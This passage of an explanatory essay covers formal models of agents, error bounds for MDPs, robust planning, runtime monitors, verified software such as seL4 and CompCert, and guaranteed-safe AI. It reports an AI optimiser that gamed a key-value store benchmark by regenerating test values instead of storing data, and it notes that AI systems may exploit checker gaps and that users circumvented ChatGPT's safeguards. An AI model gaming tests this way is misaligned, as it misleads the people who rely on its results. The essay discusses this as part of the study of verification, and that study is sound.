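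Normalising the agent's predictions repairs part of this. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If the agent divides each probability by the total, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. We don't yet know whether something similar holds for random environments. Joint AIXI might also never choose the actions that cause the problem, so the negative result doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

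Another approach restores realizability. Game theorists call the corresponding assumption a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to what the others will actually do. This is hard to arrange because the players are predicting each other. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random when giving any definite answer would make that answer false.

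*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy. A program can approximate these strategies as closely as desired, but it can't compute how close it has come.

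In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the agent hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which justifies cooperating with an identical twin.

This is the most complete answer so far to the objection that formal agents stand outside their worlds, but it has substantial drawbacks. The agents are not computable, and they must all use the same oracle, which settles in advance how their predictions fit together. How an agent can safely modify itself remains an open question. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy look best. For example, an agent may be convinced that departing from its policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never test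 that belief.

### An agent made of cells

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such an agent has to keep deciding what to remember and forget. It also discusses the rival possibility that large networks converge on the simple functions behind their data. In that case, an agent trained in a good enough simulator might need no further learning in the real world.

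*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds the size difference between agent and world into the model. One example world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet suitable patterns can carry out any computation. An agent in such a world is an automaton that occupies a finite group of cells and has other cells as its inputs and outputs. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead requires knowing the colours in the 3-by-3 block around it, and predicting two steps ahead requires the 5-by-5 block.

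Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the automaton's inputs cover everything that can affect it for a given number of steps, the rest of the grid acts as a POMDP and the automaton as a policy with memory. This restores the usual boundary between agent and environment, but the agent's size now limits its capacity, and it cannot produce some sequences of behaviour. The POMDP has infinitely many states, so the theorems about finite models don't apply to it. The grid also follows a fixed rule, so nothing in it corresponds to an action the agent could have taken but didn't.

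They also propose an objective called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that maximises an approximation of it does worse if it ever stops learning, whereas an agent in a finite MDP can find the optimal rule and then stop. Interactivity rewards continued learning by design, so this result doesn't show that agents with ordinary rewards have to keep learning. In experiments where agents observed only their own actions, a deep linear network sustained its interactivity, while a standard nonlinear one collapsed.

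### Where to draw the boundary

There is often more than one reasonable boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something counts as an agent at all depends on choices made by the observer. They start from four conditions:

| Condition for agency | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where it ends, for example whether a person's stick is part of the person |
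| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in a causal model |
| It has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal, since even a rock can be said to aim at rolling downhill |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count as adaptation |

A thermostat may be an agent under one set of choices and not under another. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of these choices to later work. They don't say which choices are best, though they mention Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to treat something as an agent.

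*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that shrinks a game's screen before a neural network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the game or as part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the choice of boundary can change its optimal value function and the guarantees about its performance.

In Jiang's smallest case there are two equally likely situations and only one action, which earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The agent can't tell the situations apart and estimates 0.5 for both. If this limitation is modelled as part of the environment, there is just one situation, with an average reward of 0.5. The estimate is then exact, and a standard theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0.5. If the limitation is modelled as part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate has a mean squared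 error of 0.25. The same theorem then guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. Jiang's alternative analysis guarantees 0.5 in both cases, because it refers to situations only through the agent's own estimates, averaged over data the agent could naturally collect.

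## How much does an error in the model cost?

A model can have the right states and actions but the wrong probabilities in T. The simulation lemma limits how much such an error can change a policy's value, but it doesn't ensure that an event with probability 0 in the model will never happen. Suppose the real machine breaks directly from Good on 0.2% of runs, while T gives this event probability 0. The servicing policy's value then falls from 91.7 to 90.3, but the probability of a breakdown within 1,000 steps rises from 0 to 84%.

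### The simulation lemma

Let T be the real transition probabilities and T̂ the model's. The total-variation error for a state-action pair is the amount of probability that must move between next states to turn one row into the other. Here 0.002 must move from Good to Broken. Let ε be the largest such error over all pairs. Assume the rewards are known and not negative, and let Vmax be the largest possible value, which for the machine is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

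Now fix a policy, with real value V and predicted value V̂. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation, and subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards. With a as the policy's action in s, this leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σₛ′ [T(s, a, s′) − T̂(s, a, s′)] V̂(s′)

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The first sum is an average of gaps, so it is at most D. The second is the effect of moving probability ε between states worth between 0 and Vmax, so it is at most εVmax. Therefore D ≤ γD + γεVmax, and

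D ≤ γεVmax / (1 − γ)

For the machine, the bound is 0.9 × 0.002 × 100/0.1 = 1.8. The real value of Good is 10/0.1108 = 90.3, which is 1.5 below the prediction. If the rewards are also wrong by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

The lemma treats all misplaced probability as if it moved between the best possible state and the worst. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) give a tighter bound, which uses the model's values for the states involved. Since Good has value 91.7 in the model and Broken has value 0, the bound falls to 1.65. An equally large error in the wear rate would matter much less, because it moves probability between Good and Worn, whose values differ by only 9.2. Raising the wear rate from 0.1 to 0.102 lowers the value of Good by 0.15.

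### How errors compound

A single wrong row can make many later predictions wrong. Once the real machine has broken and the predicted one is still Good, their states continue to differ even if every other row of T̂ is correct. The simple bound accounts for this effect but overestimates it. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 19,980 for the same ε, although no value can exceed 10,000.

Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step. After 1,000 steps with ε = 0.002, it would have misplaced 200% of the probability. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after t steps the distributions differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1. Adding up the discounted differences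 gives

|V − V̂| ≤ Rmax [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

where Rmax is the largest reward. The second fraction is what an agent would earn with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε). If discounting is a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step, the model error acts as an additional chance of stopping.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 100 | 10,000 |
| Simple bound | 1.80 | 19,980 |
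| Lobel and Parr's bound | 1.77 | 6,664 |
| Actual fall in the value of Good | 1.49 | 5,864 |

Lobel and Parr prove, with a pair of two-state models, that no better bound is possible from these quantities alone. In one model, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, each step has probability ε of moving the agent from that state to one that gives no reward. The machine is close to this worst case because its direct breakdowns are transitions of this kind. With γ = 0.999 and an error of 0.002, the owner loses almost two thirds of the predicted value.

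### Planning with the wrong model

A planner also uses the model to choose the policy, which can double the loss. The model's estimate of the best policy's value may be too low, and its estimate for the chosen policy too high, each by as much as the bound allows.

Suppose that a Worn machine breaks on only 3% of runs, and the model uses a rate of 2%. Servicing is worthwhile only if the rate is above about 2.3%, so the planner decides never to service. The model predicts a value of 92.8 for this policy, but it earns 89.9, and servicing would have earned 91.7. The planner loses 1.8, far less than the 16.5 that Lobel and Parr's bound allows after doubling. In the example with direct breakdowns, the forecast was wrong but the planner loses nothing, because running a Good machine and servicing a Worn one is still the best policy.

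Kearns and Singh developed the simulation lemma to decide when a learner has enough data to trust its model of a state. The number of visits they require grows with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the permitted error in value takes 16 times as many. Later analyses need far fewer. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, considers a learner that can sample any action in any state at will. With rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within h of the best takes about

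SA / ((1 − γ)³h²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Halving h now takes only four times as many samples, and no algorithm can improve on this rate for all MDPs. For a machine-sized problem, an accuracy of 1% of the largest possible value comes to about 600,000 samples. The owner of a single machine can't sample at will, because a Broken machine gives no further data about Good ones.

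### When an impossible event is only unlikely

The table shows how the servicing policy performs as the chance of a direct breakdown rises from 0.

| Chance of a direct breakdown per run from Good | Value of Good | Broken within 1,000 steps | Broken eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 91.7 | 9% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 91.4 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 90.3 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 84.7 | over 99.9% | 100% |

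Guarantees about averages, such as the value, degrade gradually as the error grows. The risk over any fixed period also changes gradually, and Lobel and Parr's overlap argument limits it too. For ε = 0.002 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%, just above the actual 84%. But a guarantee that something never happens can fail abruptly because it covers an unlimited number of steps, so the last column jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as the rate is positive.

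The guarantee "never Broken" depends only on which entries of T are zero, so errors in the other entries don't affect it. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls the corresponding premise the Constant-Support Assumption, which means that the possible next states are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. A direct breakdown violates this assumption because T gives it probability 0. If direct breakdowns are possible, the only way to be sure of never breaking the machine is never to run it, which has a value of 0.

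### What testing can establish

A short trial would probably miss a breakdown rate of 0.002. At that rate, the probability of no direct breakdown in n runs from Good is 0.998ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 1,497 runs. About 1,500 runs from Good without a direct breakdown therefore rule out a rate of 0.002 or higher at 95% confidence, meaning that a machine with such a rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a direct breakdown rule out rates above 3/n at the same confidence.

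Estimating a rate takes more data than ruling one out. Jamieson's lecture uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. By this inequality, an owner would need about 461,000 runs to estimate the breakdown rate to within 0.002. The inequality makes no assumption about how common breakdowns are, so it overestimates the runs needed when they are rare.

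A machine that passes the test can still have a large risk of breaking. If its rate of direct breakdown is 0.0019, it passes the 1,500-run test almost 6% of the time, so the test doesn't rule this rate out at 95% confidence. Such a machine breaks within 1,000 steps with probability 82%. To show at the same confidence that the risk over 1,000 steps is below 1%, the owner would need about 270,000 runs from Good without a direct breakdown, some 300 times as many as the machine makes in 1,000 steps. "Never Broken" requires a rate of exactly 0, which no number of runs can show.

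These figures also hold only if the runs are independent and the rate stays the same. If the owner tests the machine in winter and a bearing fails only in summer heat, the owner can't estimate the summer rate from the 1,500 runs, and more winter runs wouldn't help. The same problem arises if the machine ages in a way that servicing doesn't reverse.

### Planning for the worst case

If the data leave several transition functions plausible, the planner can prepare for all of them. A robust MDP replaces T with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

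max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of V^π under P]

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent called nature chooses the probabilities from the set. If nature can choose separately for every state-action pair, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

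Value iteration still works for robust MDPs, with a small minimisation inside each step. Meggendorfer and colleagues' program solves robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute.

Consider again the owner who estimates that a Worn machine breaks on 2% of runs, and suppose the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 5%. (Direct breakdowns are impossible here.)

| Real breakdown rate when Worn | Value if the owner always runs | Value if the owner services when Worn |
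|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| 2% | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| 3% | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| 5% | 85.3 | 91.7 |

The ordinary planner always runs the machine, while the robust planner services it, because servicing yields 91.7 in the worst case and always running yields 85.3. Compared with always running, servicing yields about 1 point less if the estimate is right, about 4 less if the true rate is 1%, and 6.4 more if it is 5%.

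The cost can be much higher if the worst cases for different states can't occur together. Suppose cold weather speeds up wear and hot weather makes Worn machines break more often. A planner that assumes the worst separately for each state prepares for the coldest day's wear and the hottest day's breakdowns at once. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that uncertainty sets that vary separately by state, called rectangular, can lead to highly conservative policies. It instead links the probabilities in different states through common factors, and under a further assumption its method still finds the optimal robust policy efficiently. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that robust planning is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, which allow arbitrary links between states, even if the sets are convex.

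Linked probabilities can also make memory useful when the state is fully visible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The agent doesn't know which action leads to the reward, but it is always the same one, and the agent chooses on every second step. With γ = 0.9, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin each time and has a worst-case value of 2.4. A policy that tosses a coin once and then sticks with whichever action works has a worst-case value of 4.3. If the possible models also included one in which each action had a 50% chance of success each time, memory would no longer raise the worst-case value above 2.4.

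The modeller still has to justify the choice of 𝒫, because nothing in the robust MDP can show that the real T belongs to it. Grand-Clément suggests building 𝒫 from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies, with wider intervals for transitions that have less data. After 1,500 runs without a direct breakdown, an interval from 0 to 0.002 would be reasonable for the rate of direct breakdowns. The robust planner would then guarantee a value of only 90.3, at the test's 95% confidence, and would no longer guarantee that the machine never breaks. A modeller who varied only the transitions that appear in the log would leave that rate at 0 and get the old guarantee back without any new evidence for it. No choice of 𝒫 covers effects that the state space cannot describe.

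### Checking the model while the system runs

An operator can also compare the model with the world during use. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof covers real equipment only as far as the model is adequate. Nobody can verify in advance that a model of physical equipment is exact, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks only whether the current run fits the model used in the proof.

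Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. A controller reads the level x and sets the flow f at least once every d seconds. The verified model allows any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/d, so the tank cannot overflow before the next reading. ModelPlex produces three kinds of check:

- **The controller monitor** examines each command before it takes effect. If the flow is outside the permitted range, a verified fallback action replaces it.
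- **The model monitor** compares successive readings. The new level must equal the old level plus the flow times the elapsed time, and no more than d seconds may have passed.
- **The prediction monitor** asks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the chosen action unsafe before the next reading.

Checking only that the level is below m would be too late, because that check fails only after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex derives its checks by using a theorem prover to try to prove that the model permits the step from one reading to the next. This can't be proved for every possible pair of readings, and the conditions left unproved become the checks. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes the model monitor, the system is in a safe state. With one of their methods, the software generated controller monitors for cruise control,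 speed limits and a ground robot in under half a minute each.

In a simulation with readings every two seconds, the controller chose an unsafe inflow at 4 seconds, and the controller monitor drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow raised the level faster than expected. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the command was permitted, but the model monitor detected it at the next reading. The fallback then kept the tank safe because the disturbance was small. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that guarantees are impossible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. Real sensors are also imprecise, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the monitor can't fully observe.

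This approach suits the tank because water rises gradually, which leaves time to react. But the machine can go from Good to Broken in one step. A model monitor would detect that this step is impossible under T̂, but only once the machine was Broken. A prediction monitor that allowed for direct breakdowns would forbid every run. To prevent breakdowns without stopping production, the owner would need an early warning sign, such as a vibration that grows before the machine fails.

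Wrong probabilities are harder to notice than events the model says are impossible. If a Worn machine breaks on 30% of runs instead of the model's 20%, every step it takes is still possible under the model, so checking steps one at a time never reveals the error. The owner would have to count breakdowns over many runs, and the limits on testing apply to that count too.

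## Do proofs about a model hold up in the system that is built?

A proof about a model holds for a real system only where the system matches the model. Researchers who have tested verified software have found few or no errors in the parts that a proof covered. Most of the errors they found were in the surrounding code, the specifications and the assumptions about hardware or attackers.

### From intention to running system

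Suppose the machine's owner installs a scheduler, a program that reads a wear sensor and decides at each step whether to run or service the machine. Whether the owner gets what they want depends on five links:

| Link | Question for the scheduler | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to requirement | Is "never Broken" what the owner wants? | The owner's judgement |
| Requirement to model | Does the policy keep the modelled machine out of Broken? | A proof |
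| Model to program | Does the code follow that policy? | A proof, if someone verifies the code |
| Program to running system | Do the compiler, processor and sensor work as the code assumes? | Proofs for some parts, tests for the rest |
| Model to world | Does the real machine wear out as T describes? | Observation of the machine |

The earlier proof that the servicing policy never breaks the machine covers only the second link. A scheduler that misreads the sensor's code for Worn as Good will run Worn machines anyway. Wayne (2026) notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a language for specifying and checking designs, has the same limit, because a correct design does not automatically become correct code.

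*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement gap, which is a difference between what people want and the requirements they have recorded, and a model gap, which is a difference between the environment assumed in a check and the real one. There can also be an evaluation gap, where a test suite accepts a program that violates its requirements in some situation the model includes. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two.

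Their main example is an AI optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but instead of storing the values, it kept a seed and regenerated the benchmark's values from it. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients supply. There was also a model gap, because the benchmark used predictable values, while real clients supply arbitrary ones. More realistic test values would have narrowed the model gap without adding the missing requirement.

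"Never Broken" leaves a requirement gap too, because a scheduler that services the machine at every step meets it without producing anything.

Both gaps can be closed for a narrow enough claim. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder that must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If that is the whole requirement, and the circuit obeys fixed Boolean rules, a proof is conclusive. The proof doesn't cover timing, heat or power use. The adder also returns 44 for 200 + 100, which is wrong for a user who expected ordinary addition.

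They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it. Reasoning within a model can't reveal what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model has the same limitation.

### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

This argument is much older than AI agents. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) opened *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Proving that the program met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification also left out reflections from the moon.

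Smith pointed out that a computer acts in the world, while its program deals with a model that omits most of the world. A "proof of correctness" shows that the program agrees with a specification, and both are descriptions written in terms of some model. Smith therefore wanted to call the result relative consistency. The proof doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and Smith thought computer science had no theory that could.

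James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, went further and concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. An algorithm is a logical structure, so theorems about it can be certain, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. To prove what it will do, the verifier needs premises such as "after this instruction, the register holds 5". Such a premise is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a real chip it is an empirical generalisation, which tests can support but not prove.

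Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ten researchers protested in a joint letter that he was attacking a claim their field didn't make, since everyone in the field knew that hardware can fail. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) saw verification as an ordinary case of applied mathematics, in which a model always differs from the thing it models. John Dobson and Brian Randell (1989) distinguished what specialists meant by verification from what outsiders took it to mean.

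The two sides disagreed more about how much a proof is worth than about what it covers. Fetzer's argument applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, since the properties of its steel also have to be measured. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. So Fetzer's argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that proofs fail to make software more reliable. To find out whether they do, we have to look at verified software.

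### The record of verified software

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the program may not apply to the code that runs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this risk for zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In the study, an AI agent spent up to four hours on each of a set of known errors in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, trying to reproduce the error with a valid program written in Rust.

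CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested it and many other compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover, and they found no wrong translations by the verified part in six processor-years of testing.

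Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked at three verified distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate over a network, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. By reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, they found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
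| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. But Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols, although even mature unverified systems often have protocol errors. The bugs clustered around the boundary of the proof, so it was clear where to test. A toolkit aimed at that boundary could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

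The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification prescribes. Among other things, this means that the kernel never crashes. The original proof assumed that the following were correct:

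- the compiler
- about 600 lines of assembly code
- the code that starts the kernel
- the hardware, including the kernel's handling of its memory caches

Devices that can write directly to memory also had to be switched off or trusted. Later work proved, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. The proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from common processors by measuring how long memory accesses take. The seL4 proofs don't model timing, so they couldn't have ruled out such leaks.

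seL4 has held up well within its assumptions. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a team of attackers was given control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and couldn't break through the kernel into the rest.

The WPA2 standard for wireless networks shows how a protocol can fail while everything proved about it remains true. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the key stays secret and that each side is who it claims to be. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke the encryption anyway:

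1. The device receives the third message, sends the fourth and installs the key.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different.
4. New packets now use the same encryption stream as earlier ones. An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can work out the contents of another.

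The attacker never learns the key and never passes the handshake as someone else, so the theorem still holds. But its model had no step for installing a key, so it could not represent a device installing one twice. Cas Cremers and colleagues (2020) knew from the attack to include reinstallation in their later model, and they proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

In October 2025, Nethermind and Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), in the proof assistant Lean. Gunton reports that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but that gaps were found only afterwards.

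### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, and effort on that scale kept verification out of most software projects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. Language models make things up, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again, so its mistakes only delay the work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

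The project started with a large collection of fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. It turned each test into a theorem that the test program exits normally on every permitted input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

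*Pre-QED* (2026) notes that each of these proofs covers only the calls that the test program makes to the library, and another program may call it differently. A proof covers a property, such as a file being unchanged after compression and decompression, only if the test's author thought to check it. The tests were written to find bugs and, according to the paper, may not always make good specifications.

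A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them because the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) checks them. People do have to trust the test program, the statement of the theorem, the formal model of the processor and operating system, the checker, and the computer it runs on. The results are for single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, while most laptops and phones use other kinds. The same library compiled for a phone is different machine code, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

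Many serious errors also cause no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A payment library can be proved never to crash and still charge the wrong customer.

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the statement being proved. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write programs and prove them correct in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a software kit, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. They consider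 this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to tell whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology, but isn't reassured to hear that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people use the term to mean so many different things.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of proof to the effects of advanced AI systems on the world. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A "guaranteed safe" AI system would instead have three components:

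- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification in the world model

For the machine that wears out, these would be T, the requirement "never Broken" and a model checker. But the definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to safety, if feasible by erring on the side of caution. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model covers those effects in the real world.

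In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could meet this condition in the near term for the threats that matter most. Engineers had verified the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but they had no proof about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson expected models of the physical world to remain rough approximations, and guarantees based on them to hold for short periods at best and require detailed data about the starting conditions. AI might help with the proofs, but he thought modelling and specification were harder, and that AI able to do them might arrive too late. Even a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser wouldn't show that a particular physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

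In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk also dismisses proofs about the networks themselves, because even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

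*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without complete data about the starting conditions. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so if all the behaviour it allows is safe, the real system's behaviour is safe too.

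The reply's boldest example is guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people. The reply suggests doing this by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out every way in. Predicting the course of an infection, by contrast, might require simulating a whole body. This cautious check would also block some useful gene therapies.

The soundness of an overapproximation still depends on facts about the world. The virus check assumes that entry into human cells is the only danger, so a virus that destroyed the wheat harvest would pass. Caution can also rule out everything useful, as it does for the machine that wears out once the model allows for direct breakdowns.

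The two sides are closer on some other points than they sound. Dickson contrasts proofs with estimates, and the reply points to guarantees in between, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. The reply accepts that guarantees may cover only short periods, and proposes a design in which a simple backup controller can take over. The verifier then needs to show only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps. Running a Good machine passes this test if the worst that can happen is wear, because the backup can service it. The reply relies on cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to identify the machine on the table.

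The comparison with bridges is imperfect because an AI system that revises its work until a checker accepts it may find whatever the checker missed, whereas wind and traffic don't search for a bridge's weak points. Krentsel and colleagues say this is why old gaps have become more dangerous. The reply offers a defence for some tasks. If the verifier also proves that only one solution meets the specification, the AI can either give that solution or decline, so it can't hide anything harmful in its choice. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, and the reply suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose among them.

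The reply also limits the programme's scope. It does not promise complete safety, and it says the programme is unlikely to produce safe chatbots because language is too open a domain to specify. It describes electrical grids, supply chains and secure software as better prospects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, funded research in this direction through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

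Since then, verifiers have advanced much more visibly than world models. The world model behind the no-crash proofs describes a processor and an operating system, which engineers built to follow written rules. No comparable model exists for an epidemic or for the people who talk to a chatbot. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The reply also describes this as a likely source of early benefits, since it would leave attackers fewer bugs to exploit. But proving that a library never crashes does not prevent an AI system from misusing it.

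## What has been guaranteed for agents built on language models?

The guarantees for agents built on language models cover parts of what they do, such as the order of steps in a fixed workflow. In the systematic review *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that no system yet formally guarantees that an agent will carry out a whole task safely. Such a guarantee is difficult partly because the agent's designer seldom knows the entries of the tuple that the theorems use.

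### The tuple, entry by entry

Researchers usually describe an agent built on a language model as a POMDP. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give it eight parts:

(S, A, T, G, O, Z, R, γ)

Here G is the set of goals a user may set, O is the set of observations and Z is the observation function. In the paper's example of a transition, an agent tries to turn off the lights in a house. The lights go off with probability 0.9, and a slow network or a system error leaves them on with probability 0.1.

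A designer could measure those two numbers by trying the switch a few hundred times. An agent that works on the web or in an office is a harder case:

| Entry | What it stands for | Does the designer know it? |
|---|---|---|
| States | The agent's own program, plus every site, file and person it deals with | Only the program's part |
| Actions | Everything the model can write, including calls to tools | Yes, but nobody could list them |
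| Transitions | How the sites, files and people respond | Rarely |
| Goals | Instructions in ordinary language | Only as words |
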